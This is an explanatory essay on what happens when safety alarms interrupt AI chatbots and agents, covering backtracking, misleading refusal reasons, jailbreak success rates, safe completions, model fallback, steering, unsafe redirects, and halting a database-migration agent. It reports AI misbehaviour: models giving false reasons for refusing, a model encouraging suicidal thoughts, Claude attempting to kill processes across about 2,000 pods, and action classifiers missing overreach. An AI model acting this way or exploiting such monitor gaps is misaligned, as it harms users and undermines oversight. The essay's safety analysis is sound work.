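The example in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* falls well short of this standard. A user asks for a manifesto urging union workers to commit violence. The model writes "Sure," resets, and then replies, "I'm not sure I understand the question." It asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way, which hints at the problem, but the claim of confusion is misleading, since the baseline model understood the same request.

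Models learn this kind of evasion from the safe answers ($y^+$) in their training data. The researchers took these answers from an existing dataset and filtered them for safety, which doesn't ensure that a refusal is informative. A developer who wants clear refusals has to include them in $y^+$ or reward them directly.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

When an outside classifier flags a response, the model has no information about why. If the software then prompts it to refuse, the model can only write a reason that fits the conversation. That reason may be correct, but the model would probably write an equally plausible one after a false alarm.

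*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) forced Llama 3.1 8B to begin its answers with "I cannot comply with that request because..." and let it continue. Refusals rose from 10.0% to 29.0% on one set of harmless prompts and from 11.0% to 23.7% on another. The forced opening caused these extra refusals, so whatever the model wrote after "because" in them was not the real reason.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the chemistry answer at the word "combination". Asked to explain, the model might tell the student that the question appeared to seek instructions for a chemical attack. The student would feel accused and might give up on a reasonable question. Support staff reading the log would find a confident justification and might not realize that the flag was a mistake.

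Having the software supply the reason would be more honest than having the model say "I realized this could be dangerous", which is false if the model hadn't noticed any danger. The software can show a fixed message based on the classifier's category, or pass that category to the model and ask it to say that an automated check stopped the answer. The category doesn't show which words raised the score, but the message "An automated safety check stopped this answer, and it may have made a mistake" is true whichever words they were.

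A model that stops on its own may also give the wrong reason for stopping. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training teaches models to react to harmless wording that happened to appear in harmful requests. A model might therefore stop because of a harmless phrase but say it stopped out of concern about chemical weapons.

When a model names the violation before backtracking, as in the 2026 method, its explanation is more likely to match that category because the category is already in the text. This doesn't show that the category caused the model to stop. *ShallowDefend* suggests a way to check such claims. Its model writes an assessment and a decision before it replies. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the decision did affect the reply.

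A developer could check a model's stated reason for stopping by removing the content it says it objected to and generating the response again. If the model still stops in the same place, the reason was probably incomplete or wrong.

### Can a model correct itself?

The argument for self-correction is that harm can be easier to recognize in a written passage than to predict from the request. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found strong evidence that models can recognize it. When they inserted the turn marker, a simple probe on the model's activations at that point separated harmful from harmless responses with over 99.5% accuracy. The probe worked even on DeepSeek models that often failed to use this information to refuse.

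*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* shows that reasoning models, which often catch their own mistakes in mathematics, don't reliably do the same with unsafe reasoning. When four DeepSeek models had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, their average share of safe answers fell from about 58% to 37%. The share for Qwen3-4B, a newer model, fell from 95% to 77%.

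Training can improve this. The RECAP training method inserts unsafe reasoning for harmful requests and overcautious reasoning for harmless ones. The model has to overrule the inserted reasoning in both cases to earn its reward, so it can't succeed by always refusing. The trained model became safer and more helpful on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Planted text may still be a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained each model on its own failures. A separate classifier checks the model's reasoning, and two unsafe verdicts in a row count as a failure. The software saves the reasoning up to the first unsafe point, later restarts the model from there, and rewards it if it reaches a safe answer. It discards old failures as new ones arrive, so the examples reflect the model's current mistakes. The method can only teach recovery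 from failures that the classifier detects.

The attack results for the reset token are the best reason for caution. Gemma reset 92.7% of the time when a harmful opening was planted in its answer, but only 23.5% of the time against AutoDAN, an attack that repeatedly rewrites jailbreak prompts. 60.0% of the AutoDAN attacks succeeded. The planted openings were someone else's text and followed ordinary requests. Under AutoDAN, a jailbreak prompt had led the model to write the harmful text itself, and that prompt was still in its context when it had to judge the text.

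Llama reset much more often against the same attack, in 84.5% of responses, yet 37.0% of the attacks succeeded. Even if all 15.5% of responses without a reset were harmful, the model must have reset and then written something harmful in at least another 21.5%. The researchers had found that answers after a reset were almost always safe, but they measured this on ordinary test prompts. When a model is under attack, the answer it writes after a reset needs checking as much as the original did.

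Self-correction can also disappear when a developer fine-tunes the model. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took a model that had learned to refuse partway through a response and fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 50 training steps, its refusal rate following 100 tokens of planted harmful text fell from 90% to 10%. Their probe still detected more than 99% of harmful cases after 1,000 steps.

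A model already writing harmful text shouldn't be the only safeguard against it. It's reasonable to let the model try to refuse first, because it can write a better refusal than a prewritten message. But an outside detector should keep running, check the replacement text too, and halt the response if the model hasn't stopped writing harmful text within a short, fixed number of tokens. The software can then show its own notice, which the attacker's prompt can't influence.

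## Redirecting to a safer answer or a different model

After a refusal, the user has only the advice that came before it. A redirect replaces the dangerous part with something useful, such as an explanation of why mixed cleaning products release gas that leaves out the amounts and conditions. The same model or a different one can write the replacement. In either case, the replacement can also be harmful because it is new text.

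### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of how this fails. They asked o3, a model trained this way, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. It answered in full when they worded the request as a technical exercise, but refused when they asked for the same details more bluntly.

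A safe completion gives the harmless part of what the user asked for and leaves out the dangerous part. Training is based on evaluating the answer rather than the user's intent. The model first learns to imitate examples from a reasoning model that has OpenAI's written safety policy in its prompt. The reasoning model either answers fully, gives general guidance without usable detail, or declines with a short reason and some alternatives. The training examples omit the policy, so the model being trained must learn to apply it without seeing it.

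In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ scores safety from 0 to 1 and $h$ scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. A model can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives. With invented scores, the chemistry question might look like this:

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
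| Full details of how to produce the gas | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Why the gas forms, how to store the products, and first aid | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same, plus some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Because the scores multiply, a clearly dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets very little. But the last answer scores higher than the one above it, which doesn't violate the policy. The reward therefore lets a model trade a small violation for a large gain in helpfulness, even though the stated aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. A developer who wants a firm limit could set the reward to zero when $s$ falls below, say, 0.95.

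Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, and also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. The smaller models are the fairer test because GPT-5 Thinking is better than o3 in many other ways. In the smaller models, the new training made answers to dual-use requests safer and raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale.

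Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy agreed. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the matched model's safe completions as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's answers. They found the safe completion more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30%.

The remaining failures were also milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The matched pair showed a similar shift, but the model with the new training was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

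All of these tests used complete answers, so they don't show how well a model switches to a safe completion halfway through a dangerous one. After an alarm, the software could stop the chemistry answer and restart the model with an instruction to cover only the harmless part. A developer could also use safe completions as the replacement answers when training a model to backtrack. Both methods seem likely to work, but a developer would have to test them.

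OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document's purpose. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The listed changes don't mention safe completions, but an answer that leaves out what the student asked for without saying so would be hard to reconcile with that heading. A safe completion should therefore probably mention the omission.

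### Trying again from the last safe sentence

Software can also make a model go back and try again without any special training. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) proposes a system in which a classifier checks the text each time the model finishes a claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the classifier flags the claim, the software deletes it and the model continues from the end of the previous one. The model chooses tokens partly at random, so its next attempt may be different. If the model gets stuck, the software disturbs its stored internal state to push it toward a different continuation.

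The claim-by-claim method took under 5 seconds per prompt when it reused earlier computation, while writing ten complete answers and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds. The claim-by-claim method also had a lower average risk.

Kang and colleagues also use a sample of test prompts to calculate an upper limit on the average risk. For example, if 1,000 test prompts had an average risk score of zero, their formula would give a limit of about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the risk score comes from a classifier, so the limit covers only harm the classifier can recognize. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and attackers can write prompts that don't.

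As with automatic retries after a halt, each new attempt is another chance for harmful text to get through. Suppose that at "The combination that makes the most gas is", the model would continue harmfully 90% of the time, and the classifier misses 5% of harmful claims and never flags safe ones. If the software halts at the first flag, a harmful claim gets through 4.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05). If it keeps trying until a claim passes, the chance is

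$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1} \approx 31\%$$

A limit of one retry would keep it to about 8%. So this method works much better when a model has started producing harmful output on its own than when an attacker has caused it. When an attacker is the cause, the software should soon stop retrying and either halt or switch to something else.

### Giving the model another way to finish

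Sometimes a model produces harmful text because the task seems to require it. *SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) studies coding tasks such as testing a filter for toxic language. The model receives a file with blanks, and a program reports an error until the blanks contain harmful text. No one asks for the harmful text directly, but filling in the blanks with it is the obvious way to finish the task.

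A general reminder to be safe leaves the model with the same unfinished task. Pan and colleagues instead used the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, to tell the model to let the test fail, write "Refused." and leave the blanks as they are.

Across seven models, the share of attempts that produced the most harmful grade of text fell from 71.2% to 8.0%, while a general safety reminder reduced it only to 55.0%. GPT-5.2 fell to 0%, but MiniMax M2.7 still produced such text 26.7% of the time. Only the most harmful grade counted as a failure, so some apparent successes may have contained less harmful but still unsafe text.

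For Grok 4.1 Fast, removing the permission to fail from the instruction raised the rate from 4.0% to 49.3%. Replacing the description of the situation with a vague phrase about harmful content raised it to 90.3%, about the same as having no defence. This suggests that when an alarm fires on the chemistry answer, "leave out how to produce the gas and explain first aid instead" should work better than "be careful". However, the experiments didn't test this directly, because the instruction was in place from the start.

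Such an instruction can also block legitimate work. People who test toxicity filters need toxic examples, and this instruction tells the model never to write them. The main experiments measured only how much harmful text got through, so it is hard to know how much useful work the instruction would block. The fixed reply "Refused." also doesn't help an honest user, so a developer who borrows the idea should replace that reply with a useful answer.

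### Steering the model as it writes

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed set of numbers that pushes them in a chosen direction. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for the best place in the model to do this. They used pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. Layer by layer, they copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured how far this moved the next-word prediction toward the harmless version. The largest shifts came from layers near the end of the model, but not the last one.

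Ganguli and Moraffah then steered three of these layers toward the harmless direction. In their examples, a request for a bomb tutorial produced text about a "shell costume for a costume party", and a request for help with identity theft produced a plain refusal. Overall, the defence improved by only about 4%, which doesn't support their description of it as potent. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

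The costume answer also shows how steering can mislead an honest user. Someone who asked about a bomb would notice the change of subject, but the student might not. If steering turned the end of the chemistry answer into "baking soda and vinegar, which makes a great party volcano", the student could think this was the dangerous pair, and the developer would have created a decoy by accident. A fixed push toward "harmless" changes which words are likely but doesn't check whether the new sentence is true or answers the question.

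A better target would be a response that still addresses the question. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for this by keeping the model's refusals but steering their content toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

Steering can also keep a model in character. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), several of them Anthropic researchers, recorded the activations of three models as they played 275 roles, including consultants, pirates and ghosts. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the models' normal behaviour, which gave a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual helpful-assistant character.

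Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to push models away from that character. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers mitigated this by keeping the activations within a normal range, a technique they call activation capping.

Suppose the normal range along this direction starts at 3. The software leaves a value of 5 unchanged but adds 2 to a value of 1, so it uses the same measurement to detect a problem and to set the size of the correction. Lu and colleagues report fewer harmful or bizarre responses without a loss of ability.

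Capping probably wouldn't help with the chemistry answer. The researchers found that how-to questions and coding kept models in their assistant character, and a model can explain something dangerous in a calm, helpful tone. Capping makes more sense for long emotional conversations, where the change in character is part of the harm.

### Handing the answer to another model

In a fallback, a different model takes over. Suppose the student is using a developer's application built on Claude Fable 5, and a classifier fires after 300 tokens of the answer. The switch happens only if the developer has turned fallback on, whereas Claude's own apps switch models by default. The replacement depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity.

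What happens to the 300 tokens depends on whether the application streams the answer:

| | Streaming | No streaming |
|---|---|---|
| What the student sees | The 300 tokens, then Opus 5's continuation | Only Opus 5's answer |
| What Opus 5 receives | The conversation and the visible text so far | The conversation without the 300 tokens |
| Position of the handover marker | Between the two models' text | Before Opus 5's answer |
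| Who gets charged for the 300 tokens | The developer | The developer |

The marker is a small piece of data that names both models and gives the refusal category, if there is one. The opening message of a stream has already named Fable 5 as the model responding, so an application that ignored the marker would credit Fable 5 with text that Opus 5 wrote. The developer can use the marker to show a line such as "Opus 5 continued this answer". Anthropic also tells developers to keep the marker in place when they send the conversation back for the next turn.

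Opus 5 receives only Fable 5's visible text, not its private reasoning or any unfinished tool call. Losing the tool call is a bigger problem for agents than for the student.

A less obvious risk of the streaming version is that Opus 5 has to continue the text that was flagged, which puts it in much the same position as a prefilling attack would. Anthropic normally doesn't let developers write the beginning of Opus 4.8's answers, but *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes an exception that lets a developer's own software pass along the interrupted text. Opus has its own safety training and classifiers, so this may rarely cause harm. Still, anyone testing a fallback should include answers that stop just before the dangerous detail, since those test the replacement model hardest.

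After a fallback, Anthropic's API stores which model took over for about an hour and sends later turns in the conversation straight to it, as long as the developer's requests still have fallback turned on. This avoids a predictable refusal on every turn. These later turns have no fallback marker because no model declined them, so the application has to check which model answered. Claude's apps stay on the replacement model until the user switches back.

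One false alarm can therefore affect the student's whole conversation. If they next ask for help with a history essay, Opus 5 will answer that too, although nothing about the essay is dangerous. Something the student didn't write may have triggered the alarm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, web search results and anything else the model reads.

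Some requests have no fallback:

- Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's private reasoning outright, presumably because it wants to protect the weaker models' reasoning too.
- Requests that a developer submits as a batch can't switch automatically, so the developer has to collect the refused ones and resend them.
- Claude Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, though a developer's own software can retry on another model.
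- If the replacement model is overloaded, the refusal stands.

A busy service could therefore give the same student an answer in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon. The application needs a refusal message ready even when fallback is on.

### When a weaker model is safer

Fallback makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's ability. For example, Opus 5.5 passes flagged biology questions to Opus 5, but Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long research tasks that could create serious risk. For the chemistry question, a much weaker model can also identify which cleaning products react, so switching models helps only if the replacement declines the dangerous part.

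A case from June 2026 shows the limits of this approach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The change did little to keep attackers from finding these particular vulnerabilities, and it caused more false alarms in ordinary coding.

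Anthropic blocks such requests to create a safety margin. If the classifiers also stop harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, an attacker who gets slightly past them still hasn't reached anything dangerous. This is a good argument for a wide margin, and fallback reduces the harm to users whose requests are wrongly flagged. A programmer in that position gets a lower-quality answer but still gets help with the bug.

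OpenAI has redirected users both to more careful models and to less capable ones. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. A weaker model would be a poor choice for these conversations because a person in distress needs a more considered answer. In early 2026, OpenAI rerouted flagged cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Whether a provider may make such switches without telling the user is disputed.

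Companies have also created ways for professionals to avoid repeated false alarms. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company introduced two levels of access for approved security defenders in August 2026. Anthropic has verification programmes for security work and for life-science organizations. These measures help a vaccine laboratory more than they help the student asking about bleach, who is unlikely to apply for verification.

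### Redirects that still cause harm

The main danger of redirection is that a model declines the request and then helps with it anyway. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "Unsafe Redirect" and counts it as a separate type of failure. It tested seven models on 500 prompts involving risks to children. In one, a user wanted to use the wifi networks in a friend's screenshot to work out where a photo was taken. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it couldn't look up the location, but then explained how such searches work and named a public service that would do it.

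The share of unacceptable responses ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. The most common failure was producing something directly usable, such as a script or working code. The second most common was an unsafe redirect, which accounted for most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures.

The line between a safe redirection and a harmful one isn't always clear. When a user asked how to find and befriend isolated children on a game server, GPT-5.4 refused, then suggested keeping all communication in public channels and involving parents. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues classify this as a harmful pivot because the advice followed the structure of the original request. But the advice they quote would protect children if followed. Parents agreed with each other only moderately often, and the automated judges agreed with parents at about the same rate.

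The benchmark also doesn't penalize unnecessary refusals. A model that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request" would pass 99.9% of the time. A developer who relied on this test alone might conclude that redirection is never worthwhile.

Safe-completion training could encourage unsafe redirects if the safety score is unreliable. In their evaluation, Yuan and colleagues give suitable alternatives that "advance the user's stated goal" three out of four points for helpfulness. That is appropriate for the student, but an attacker's stated goal may be the harm itself, in which case only the safety score would penalize the redirect. CAREBench doesn't compare training methods, so it can't show whether safe-completion training encouraged unsafe redirects in GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 failed on 21.7% of the prompts, so OpenAI's later models don't necessarily have the problem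 to the same degree.

Tests that look for phrases such as "I cannot" would count an unsafe redirect as a success if it opens with a refusal. A reviewer can catch more unsafe redirects by deleting the refusal and asking whether the rest would help someone who wanted the original answer. In the chemistry case, "I can't explain how to make the gas, but these are the amounts to avoid" fails this check, while advice on ventilation passes. The detector should apply the same check using the original question, because a replacement can look harmless on its own.

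Whether the risk is worth taking depends largely on how often the alarm is right. As before, let $p$ be the share of alarms that are right and $H$ the cost of a harmful response. Let $u$ be the share of correctly flagged cases in which the redirect still causes that harm, and $G$ the benefit to a wrongly flagged user of getting a useful answer instead of a halt. If a halt prevents the harm completely, redirecting is better when

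$$(1-p)G > p\,u\,H$$

Suppose one redirect in five fails, so $u$ is 0.2. If 9% of alarms are correct, redirecting is better when $H$ is less than about 51 times $G$. If 90% are correct, $H$ must be less than about 0.6 times $G$, which is rarely true of serious harm. Redirecting is therefore a good response to a doubtful alarm about moderate harm, but not when an attack is nearly certain.

For the worst harms, $H$ could be millions of times $G$, so redirecting makes sense only if $u$ is close to zero. A fixed message with emergency advice can meet that condition because people can check it beforehand. A weaker model can too if it lacks the ability to do the damage, but a developer should measure that ability before relying on the model.

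## Interrupting an agent partway through a task

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave a change half made, because the tool calls that would have completed it never run. When a chatbot is stopped partway through a response, the user loses a paragraph at most.

Suppose a company has an agent move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in batches of 1,000. For each batch, the agent saves the records to a temporary file, deletes them from the old database and writes them to the new one. The alarm fires when the agent has deleted batch six but hasn't yet written it. The new database now holds 5,000 records, the old one holds 4,000, and the other 1,000 exist only in the temporary file.

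Agents often work in a temporary computing environment that disappears when the session ends. Halting an agent can therefore itself destroy data, such as a file containing the records of 1,000 customers.

### Halt, undo, finish the batch or pause

A safe stopping point is a point in a task where stopping leaves nothing half-changed. This migration has one after each batch reaches the new system. The table shows where the records would be after each response, assuming the temporary file survives.

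| Response | Old system | New system | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Undo batch six | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Undo the whole migration | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish batch six, then stop | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Pause for approval | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000, until someone decides |

An agent should halt partway through a task if its next action could do more harm than leaving the task unfinished. For example, if the next call would send the customer file to an unknown address, halting is better even if it leaves 1,000 records missing. Halting between batches is also fine.

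Undoing work makes sense when the task itself looks wrong. If the new database turns out to belong to someone stealing the records, finishing batch six would give the thief another 1,000. The software should instead put that batch back in the old system. It can also delete batches one to five from the thief's database, but this doesn't remove any copies the thief has already made.

Even in a legitimate migration, undoing everything can cause damage. If a customer in batch two changed their address in the new system an hour ago, restoring the original record would erase the change. The older a step is, the more likely something now depends on it, so undoing only the last step is usually safer than undoing them all.

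The agent should finish the batch when the alarm is unrelated to the remaining step. For example, a record in batch six might contain a pharmacist's note about an overdose that a classifier misclassified as harmful. A single write would restore the 1,000 customers, probably within seconds. The permission should cover only that write, with the file and destination already fixed, because an agent told to "finish up safely" could reasonably think this includes the last four batches.

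Pausing is right when someone can answer soon and has information the system lacks, such as who owns the new database. Suppose each customer logs in once every ten days on average. About four of the missing customers would try to log in each hour, so a ten-minute pause would affect about one person and a twelve-hour pause about 50. Restoring batch six before pausing is often better, because the person deciding can take their time while nothing is missing.

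### Making the task safe to stop

Most of this trouble comes from deleting each batch before writing it. If the agent wrote the batch to the new system, checked it and then deleted the old copy, a halt at any moment would leave at most 1,000 duplicates. Staff would have to work out which copies were current, but no records would be missing. It would be safer still to copy all 10,000 records and delete nothing until a person had checked the result, but the company would have to store everything twice for a while and keep the two copies consistent.

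Smaller batches help less than they seem to. With batches of 100 records instead of 1,000, an alarm could leave at most 100 records deleted and not yet written, but the agent would be between deleting and writing ten times as often.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks models to consider, before taking an irreversible action, what would happen if their plan failed or if a crash or stop-work request shut the system down. OpenAI suggests backing up the current state, doing a dry run, recording each action and how to reverse it, and keeping the work easy for authorized people to follow and interrupt. In one example, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead.

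The same version requires the user and the agent to agree on a scope, which covers what the agent may do, which side effects (such as spending money, sending emails and deleting files) are acceptable, and when the agent must pause. Every scope has a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may not go outside its scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

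Limiting an agent's scope and time helps prevent overreach, but it can also interfere with repairs. If restoring batch six requires the backup system and the scope covers only the two databases, the agent has to leave the records missing while it asks for access. The timer could also run out between the delete and the write. The scope should therefore include repair actions from the start, and the agent shouldn't begin a batch that it may not have time to finish.

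OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, including on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document reorganized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The older advice on side effects is therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's position, but developers who need the exact rules should read the current text.

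Claude's Constitution puts more weight on timing. It advises Claude to raise concerns before a task rather than abandon it midway, because an unfinished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. It also asks Claude to take special care just before a destructive action, when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. At other times, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer. In the migration, the agent should have questioned the delete-first order before starting batch one.

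Both documents guide the model's own decisions. But an outside classifier can fire between any two steps, however carefully the model has planned, so the surrounding software needs its own procedure for handling interruptions.

### What to do when the alarm fires

1. Block the next action, including any that subagents or scheduled jobs are about to take. Keep the agent's files and working environment.
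2. Record what has already happened.
3. Classify each step as reversible or not.
4. Repair the damage or undo the unfinished step.
5. Report what happened, what the repair changed and what nobody can reverse.

The record should come from the software that ran the tool calls, because the agent's own summary may be incomplete or wrong. For batch six, it might look like this:

| Step | Status | Reversible? |
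|---|---|---|
| Save batch six to a file | Done | Nothing to reverse, but keep the file |
| Delete batch six from the old system | Done | Yes, while the file or a backup exists |
| Write batch six to the new system | Blocked | Nothing to reverse |
| Email the first 5,000 customers about the move | Done | No, though the company can send a correction |

If the agent had already sent a write when the alarm fired, the log may show a request without a reply, leaving it unclear whether the write succeeded. The software should then check the new system before sending the batch again, or 1,000 customers could end up with two accounts. A developer can also prevent duplicates by having each write replace any existing record with the same customer number.

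The repair should start with whatever is getting worse. Missing customers can't log in, so batch six comes before a correction to the email. The final report might read:

> The agent moved batches one to five. It deleted batch six from the old system at 14:02, and an automatic check then stopped it. A recovery program restored all 1,000 records at 14:03. Batches seven to ten are still in the old system. The agent had already emailed 5,000 customers about the move.

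### Who should carry out the repair

The agent is the most convenient choice for making the repair because it has the task in its context. Using it is acceptable when the alarm was plainly false or concerned the text of one customer's record. But if someone may have hijacked the agent, or if it chose the harmful action itself, the developer can't trust its repair. An agent following planted instructions could restore batch six with altered bank details.

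A small program, written and tested before the migration starts, is a better choice. It reads the log, restores the batch from the file and counts the records. Nobody can persuade it to do something else, but it can fix only the failures its author expected. For other failures, a second model with access to only the two databases could propose a repair for a person to approve. That person shouldn't be the user if the alarm suggests that the user is the thief.

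The second model should work from the log of tool calls, not the first agent's messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains a similar choice for the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's messages from the classifier's input so that Claude can't persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. When Anthropic tried including those messages and the results of tool calls, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

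### How Claude Code handles a blocked action

In auto mode, Claude Code works without asking the user to approve each action. It can read files and edit the project it's working on without a check. Before it runs most commands, contacts a website or changes files elsewhere, a classifier decides whether to allow the action. The classifier's quick first stage leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flagged.

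A block stops one action and lets the agent carry on. Claude receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with the reason and an instruction to respect the boundary. It should look for a safer way to do the task rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops Claude and hands control to the user. If Claude is running where it can't ask anyone, the system ends the process.

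False alarms do much less harm if the agent can continue after a blocked action. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. A migration with three calls per batch needs 30 calls. If each false block ended the session, and the errors were independent, about 11% of such migrations would end early, as would about 87% of tasks with 500 calls. When the agent can continue, according to Anthropic, a false block leads to a single retry, and Claude usually finds another way.

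As with repeated requests to a chatbot, each retry gives an agent another chance to get a harmful action past the classifier. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user allowed. If misses were independent, an agent that tried three such actions would get at least one through about 43% of the time, though the true figure is probably lower.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, "Move these records" may or may not permit deleting the old copies, and the company should state which in its instructions.

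Checking actions one at a time can also create the batch-six problem. The classifier might allow the delete because the user requested it, then block the write because it doesn't recognize the new database. In an unattended run, the process would end after three failed attempts, leaving 1,000 records missing. The company can list the new database as trusted beforehand and set the recovery program to run whenever the process ends early.

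It can also have the agent submit the whole batch as one chained command. Claude Code's classifier treats such a chain as a single action, so it would evaluate the delete and the write together. The command could still fail halfway for ordinary reasons, which is another reason to write before deleting.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a long session inside Anthropic in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors in the middle of training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, so there was nothing to repair. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would surely include changes to a customer database.

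### Whether people read what they approve

Pausing for approval works only if the person asked pays attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work while approving or refusing Claude Code's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

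The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than people who were. But real users behave similarly. They approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

Problems are easier to notice in a plan than in individual commands, which is a practical reason to raise concerns early. A manager would be more likely to notice "delete, then write" in a ten-line plan than in the sixth identical request for approval. OpenAI also warns in its Model Spec that frequent confirmations for trivial actions can train users to approve everything. A request that follows an alarm should therefore look different from a routine one. It should first state that 1,000 records are missing, then offer specific choices, such as restoring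 the batch or finishing it.

### Tool calls and subagents at a handover

If a classifier stops one Claude model and another takes over, the new model may have no record of what the first one did during the interrupted response. Completed tool calls from earlier turns remain in the conversation.

When the developer sends that response back for the next turn, Anthropic tells them to remove any tool calls their own software was supposed to run that were made before the handover. Calls to tools on Anthropic's servers stay only if they have a result. During streaming, the replacement model receives only the text of that response, without even the completed tool calls.

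Discarding the partial output works well if the dropped call never ran, but it can't reverse a call that has already run. An application might run each call as soon as the model finishes writing it, without waiting for the stop reason. Suppose it deletes batch six this way, and the classifier then stops the response. The delete call disappears from the conversation. The replacement model looks for batch six in the old system, finds nothing, and may conclude that the batch has already moved. The application should wait for the stop reason before running anything, and give the replacement model an up-to-date log.

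In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, an interrupted session goes idle. This prevents further damage but doesn't repair anything, so batch six would stay missing until someone acted.

Agents also delegate work to subagents, which are separate model sessions with their own instructions. The fallback setting on the main agent's request doesn't cover calls that subagents make from inside a tool, so each subagent needs its own fallback setting. Otherwise, if the main agent gives each batch to a subagent, the one handling batch six could stop while the other nine continue, and the main agent might still report success. An agent and its subagents can also produce several refusals in one turn, so Anthropic recommends setting the retry limit per request.

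OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agent to make sure its subagents keep to the agreed scope and obey stop-work requests. A developer shouldn't rely on the main agent to pass on a stop request, since the alarm may have just stopped that agent. It's more dependable to send every subagent's tool calls through one piece of software that can refuse them all.

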